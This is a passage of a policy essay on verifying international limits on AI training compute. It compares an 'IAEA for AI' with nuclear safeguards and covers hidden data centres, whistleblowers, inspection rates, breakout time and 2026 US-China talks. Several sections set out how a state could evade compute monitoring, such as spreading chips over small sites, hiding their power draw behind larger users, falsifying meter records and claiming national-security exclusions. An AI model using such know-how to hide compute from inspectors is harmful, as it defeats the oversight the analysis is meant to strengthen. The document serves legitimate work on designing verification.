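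Utilities already look for hidden electricity users. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 chips. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%.

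The records would be much less useful if the chips shared a meter with a factory or hospital. Parshall assumes the host would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide them. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips this way, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. The table shows how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years.

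| Size of the secret training run | 16-chip sites needed to finish in two years | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

A smaller run is harder to find because it needs fewer sites, so efficiency gains would greatly increase the number of inspections needed. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model sixfold, 22 sites could replace 131, and inspectors would need to make about 15,000 visits a year instead of 2,649. A limit on memory would help mainly against the largest runs. Under the draft treaty's limit, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need nearly 34,000 sites of this size.

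Parshall notes that the American workplace-safety regulator makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so numbers like these are possible within one country. They would be very large for an international agency, since the IAEA carries out only about 3,000 verifications a year worldwide. The inspectors would also need wider rights than the Additional Protocol provides. It doesn't allow random searches of ordinary businesses, and its usual 24 hours' notice would leave enough time to move 16 chips.

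The estimates also depend on favourable assumptions: that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit a site that has them, that the chips use power from the grid, and that the meter readings have not been falsified. A company would struggle to falsify its utility's records, but a government might be able to order the utility to do it. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the network, or another way to check the figures.

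### People who know about the site

A whistleblower can report a hidden data centre of any size. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited for OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them in core roles, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The credits probably omit many others who would notice a secret project, such as the people who built and maintained the data centres.

If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 85 people it would be 57%, and with 20 it would be 18%. Real people don't decide independently, and a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. AI may also take over more of the engineering, so that fewer people need to know. Spreading the chips over many buildings, however, increases the number of people involved, because the project needs more electricians, technicians and landlords.

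Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, along with anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Employees could also be shown some of what their employer had declared, since they can't report an omission without knowing what was declared. Interviews might get information from employees who would never come forward but are bad at lying.

Inspectors would still have to confirm any tip. If a whistleblower named a building, they would need to get there before someone removed the chips, or find records showing that the chips had been there.

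### Does past training leave a trace?

The IAEA's environmental sampling can find particles in a building years after nuclear work there has stopped. AI training leaves no comparable trace in a building, so the closest substitutes are records that third parties made at the time, such as electricity bills, archived satellite images and invoices for chips or cooling equipment.

An old electricity bill might show that a supposedly empty warehouse used 730,000 kWh a month, equivalent to a constant 1 MW. The bill alone would not show whether the warehouse was used for training an AI model, mining cryptocurrency or freezing food, and someone might have deleted or altered it. An agreement could require utilities to keep hourly readings for five years and store copies abroad, so that inspectors could check a tip that arrived late.

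The finished model is a trace too, but it takes up little space and doesn't show where its owner trained it. If the owner used it widely, unexpected scientific, economic or military advances might arouse suspicion. Baker and colleagues warn that these signs might appear only after the model had done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

### How much assurance is enough?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

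Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and 7% with seven. Either number of visits would be useful only if other evidence pointed inspectors to the right tremor or even a small risk of discovery deterred the cheater.

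Daley takes three warnings for AI from the history of arms control:

- Evidence of compliance often comes with secrets. Data that reveals a hidden training run may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work.
- Better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A government has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could learn from data it hands over today.
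- Science cannot settle what counts as "adequate" verification. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and demand that inspectors be able to detect it.

Daley thinks these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying makes governments share less, which leaves more uncertainty about cheating. Domestic critics then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He would have both sides test the methods together before they negotiate, including how much secret information each method reveals, and publish the remaining uncertainty without explaining how to cheat. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later nuclear test ban, and an AI version would have to be much faster.

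Parshall offers a way to think about the level itself. A rational cheater is deterred if:

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A company that expected to gain $1 billion from a secret run and faced a $9 billion fine would be deterred by a chance of detection above 10%. If the fine were only $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. A government that valued a lead in AI at 19 times the harm from any likely sanctions would cheat unless the chance was above 95%. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker detection, but governments have often failed to agree on penalties for one another.

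The formula also assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the gain, which is true only if inspectors find the site before the model is finished and copied. Daley similarly says that late detection provides information but not a warning. In Parshall's example of 131 sites, inspectors visiting at a steady rate would have an even chance of finding one after about five and a half months, with less than a quarter of the training done. For a treaty, that even chance of early discovery may matter more than the 95% chance of finding a site by the end of the two years.

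No combination of these measures could show that a country had no secret training. A more realistic standard would be a good chance of detecting a run several times larger than the agreed limit while there was still time to respond. Inspectors could probably meet that standard for a single site with tens of thousands of chips, unless the country had made a great effort to hide it. For a few thousand chips spread over many buildings, they would depend mainly on chip records and whistleblowers.

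## Would the leading AI powers accept inspection?

Most of the computing an AI inspectorate would need to check is in two countries that have never accepted full IAEA safeguards. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Both are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they choose which of their plants to open to the IAEA. If an AI agreement copied this arrangement, full inspection would cover at most the remaining 10% of that computing power.

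The exemption is easier to defend for nuclear material, because the treaty already lets the five nuclear-weapon states have weapons. A limit on training compute would matter most in the countries that train the largest models, so exempting them would defeat its purpose.

### Voluntary offers

While governments were negotiating the treaty, West Germany, Japan and others worried about competing with uninspected American companies. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson answered that the United States would open its nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer within days. France, the Soviet Union and China followed, and by 1989 all five had agreements in force.

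Under its safeguards agreement, the United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants and can later remove plants from it. The IAEA usually inspects only a few, because its budget is small and inspecting a country that already has nuclear weapons does little to stop them from spreading. Its yearly conclusion covers only the nuclear material it selected for inspection, not the country as a whole.

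Besides easing the worry about competition, such offers can give inspectors practice at unusual plants. But inspectors cannot verify a national limit by checking only the sites a government offers. If a government had ten data centres with 100,000 chips each and offered eight, inspectors could account for every operation at those eight while the other two performed 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, about 60 times the EU threshold.

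### The American national security exclusion

The United States also accepted the whole model text of the Additional Protocol, but its version, in force since January 2009, has a large exception for cases in which the IAEA would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to places and information associated with them. The American government decides for itself when the exception applies, and it may choose managed access instead of keeping inspectors out.

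The exclusion is fairly easy to apply to nuclear plants, because the United States makes nuclear weapons at government sites and generates nuclear power mostly at commercial ones. But AI developers sell much the same models to businesses and armed forces, and may run both kinds of work on the same chips. If one military customer were enough to exclude a data centre, few large ones might be left to inspect.

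Exempting only the military work from inspection would not solve the problem, because even 5% of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Managed access seems more promising, since inspectors could check how many operations the military work used without seeing the code or data. A government might still object, because knowing how much computing its armed forces use would help a rival.

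### The bargain behind the treaty

States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and also commits all parties to help with the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Inspection also gives each state some evidence that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which may be worth more to it than either promise.

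Exporters later made civilian technology a stronger incentive to accept inspection. Since 1992 the main nuclear suppliers have generally sold reactors and fuel only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But in 2008 they made an exception for India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India got access to the trade without accepting the same inspections as Japan or Brazil.

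Disarmament has been harder to secure. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. States without nuclear weapons must report their uranium within 30 days, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to disarm, and they have had more than half a century to negotiate. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Because of this history, some governments may insist that an AI agreement limit the leading powers as precisely as everyone else.

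### What could an AI bargain offer?

Countries without leading AI developers would probably want chips, cloud computing and technical help. The organisers of the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

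But both powers already court these countries without asking for inspections. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. In June, 34 joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth. A government that can buy chips from one side and get help from the other has little reason to admit inspectors in return for either. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to compliant states would work much better if all the main exporters applied the same condition, as the nuclear suppliers mostly did.

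Chips are a poor basis for a bargain between Washington and Beijing. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence is the H200, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Offering better chips would therefore be politically difficult for Washington, and China might want them less each year.

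The two powers can offer each other restraint, but each has to believe that the other is keeping its side. Suppose the United States valued Chinese restraint at 10, and put the cost of its own restraint at 5 and the cost of secrets lost to inspectors at 2. It would gain from the deal only if it were more than 70% sure that China was complying:

0.7 × 10 = 5 + 2

Closer inspection would raise the United States' confidence but could also expose more secrets. If its confidence rose from 60% to 80% while the harm from lost secrets doubled to 4, it would still have a net loss of 1. Equipment that reports only a pass or fail could therefore help an agreement more than wider access for inspectors would, if both sides trusted it.

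A narrower agreement would require less confidence. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, points out that hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easier to build. He thinks governments might agree on minimum safety and security standards and audit everyone with very large amounts of compute for compliance. If the United States lost only 1 instead of 5 by following such standards, and valued China's compliance just as highly, 30% confidence would be enough. But it would probably value compliance with minimum standards less than a real slowdown.

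### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Several specialists in arms control and military technology reject the nuclear comparison. Ian Stewart made the case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, as did Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have since argued that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI. Between them, these critics raise three main objections:

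- AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, so a government that restricts it also restricts medicine, business and research.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first nuclear programmes and controlled them from the start.
- Safeguards depend on uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and have measurable physical properties. AI is largely software and knowledge, which people can copy.

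Wasil adds that governments lack a shared view of the danger and that enforcement depends on the most powerful governments. Some of these objections are much stronger against an agency that oversees AI in general than against one that only verifies training compute.

| Objection | General AI agency | Compute inspection |
|---|---|---|
| AI has too many uses | Strong. The agency would have to judge uses as different as hiring and warfare | Weak. Inspectors count operations whatever the model is for |
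| Private companies build it | Moderate. Companies know more than the agency about what is safe | Moderate. The IAEA already inspects private plants, but AI companies have more valuable secrets |
| It needs no scarce material | Strong. Much harmful use needs only a finished model | Partial. Training needs scarce chips, but fewer of them each year |
| Governments disagree about the danger | Strong | Strong. They would have no agreed reason to choose one limit over another |
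| Great powers can block enforcement | Strong | Strong |

Brundage thinks the critics have the scarcity comparison backwards. He considers the computing supply chain much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers. This is a good answer for new chips, but it doesn't address models that have already been trained. Unlike stealing uranium, copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors who count chips would find nothing missing.

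The objection about private companies also needs qualifying. Under IAEA safeguards, the state is responsible for what its companies do, and an AI agreement could work the same way. Companies' secrets make inspection more expensive and give them a reason to lobby against it, but governments still have legal authority over data centres.

The political objections are harder to answer. Wasil compares the IAEA's experience with that of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges after finding that the country had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Russia supported Syria, and the UN Security Council did not impose stricter measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW did not open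 an official investigation into the alleged violations.

Wasil still thinks international inspection is worth having. Inspectors can give governments facts they would otherwise lack, and even a temporary agreement can be useful. He would use it to gain time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, for research into making advanced AI safe. This answers the objection that agreements eventually break down, but not the objection that a great power might refuse to join.

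### Knowing the facts without having time to act

An inspectorate could also do its job well and still fail to prevent a crisis. Brundage thinks an "IAEA for AI" would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He argues that the IAEA largely had both in Iran, where few people doubted its main findings, and that the country was still bombed.

He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could track large-scale enrichment more easily than they could tell whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, they might keep track of the ten largest data centres but struggle with the largest thousand. They might also not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing down research.

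The time available for a response could be very short. Breakout time is how long a state would need to make a bomb, or the material for one, after deciding to do so. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's at about a year. An AI agreement could apply the same idea to the time a country would need to break a compute limit after expelling inspectors. With 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

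Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about three days. Other governments would barely have time to meet, let alone agree on sanctions. Extending the breakout time for 10^26 FLOP to a year would require limiting the country to about 7,900 such chips, a small fraction of what either leading power has.

The nuclear deal with Iran combined inspections with limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks, which gave other countries time to respond to a violation. The United States and China are unlikely to give up most of their chips, which they also need to serve customers. They would therefore need a response faster than diplomacy, such as chips that stop working without regular permission from both sides. Accepting that control would be a far greater concession than letting inspectors count the chips.

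### Where governments stood in late 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, called for stricter control of the most advanced AI models. The office of the President of Finland published their statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to test models before release and give outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed levels of ability.

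Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026). The non-signatories thus included the two countries with about 90% of the largest systems' computing power and four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The signatories asked governments only to consider an inspectorate, not to accept inspectors.

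Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called for something like an IAEA three years earlier, spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September. The Council would be an awkward enforcer for an AI agreement because its five permanent members, each of which can veto sanctions, are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from full inspection.

The United States and China were meanwhile negotiating a more modest arrangement. Bessent had proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After a three-day summit in Washington that month, both governments announced a communication channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety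 channel* (2026).

By November, the plans for the dialogue included sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

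The alert channel depends on a government choosing to report its own problem, so it is closer to the IAEA's emergency centre, which passes on information after nuclear accidents, than to safeguards. Shared testing methods could be more useful for verification later, because officials from both countries would get used to judging the same technical evidence.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that "minimum guardrails" for AI would be good to have. Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control or suppress the technology.

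Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be even harder to verify than a compute limit, because an inspector can count chips but can't tell from a log of an officer's approval whether he considered the strike before approving it.

None of the steps the United States and China have announced involves inspectors. The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary arrangements at home. An executive order from June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release but rules out mandatory licensing. An administration that does not require its own companies to be licensed seems unlikely to admit Chinese officials to their data centres.

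### Could other countries start without them?

Countries without leading AI developers could build parts of the verification system before the two powers agree to use it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust – and Australia can provide the verification* (2026) proposes that Australia fund research on verification and test the equipment in working data centres. Australia has less reason to inspect leniently or spy on developers because it has no leading developers of its own to protect. The article concedes that Beijing would not regard an American ally as neutral.

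The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a precedent for adopting a treaty text without consensus. Negotiators had worked by consensus, which let a single country block the text, so Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network already operates and detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspected explosion under the treaty until it enters into force. An AI coalition without the United States and China could similarly collect chip-export records, satellite images and measurements from its own data centres,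 but it could not send inspectors into American or Chinese ones.

France did not sign the September call, but in November it published a separate declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of the most advanced models alone. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before Britain takes over.
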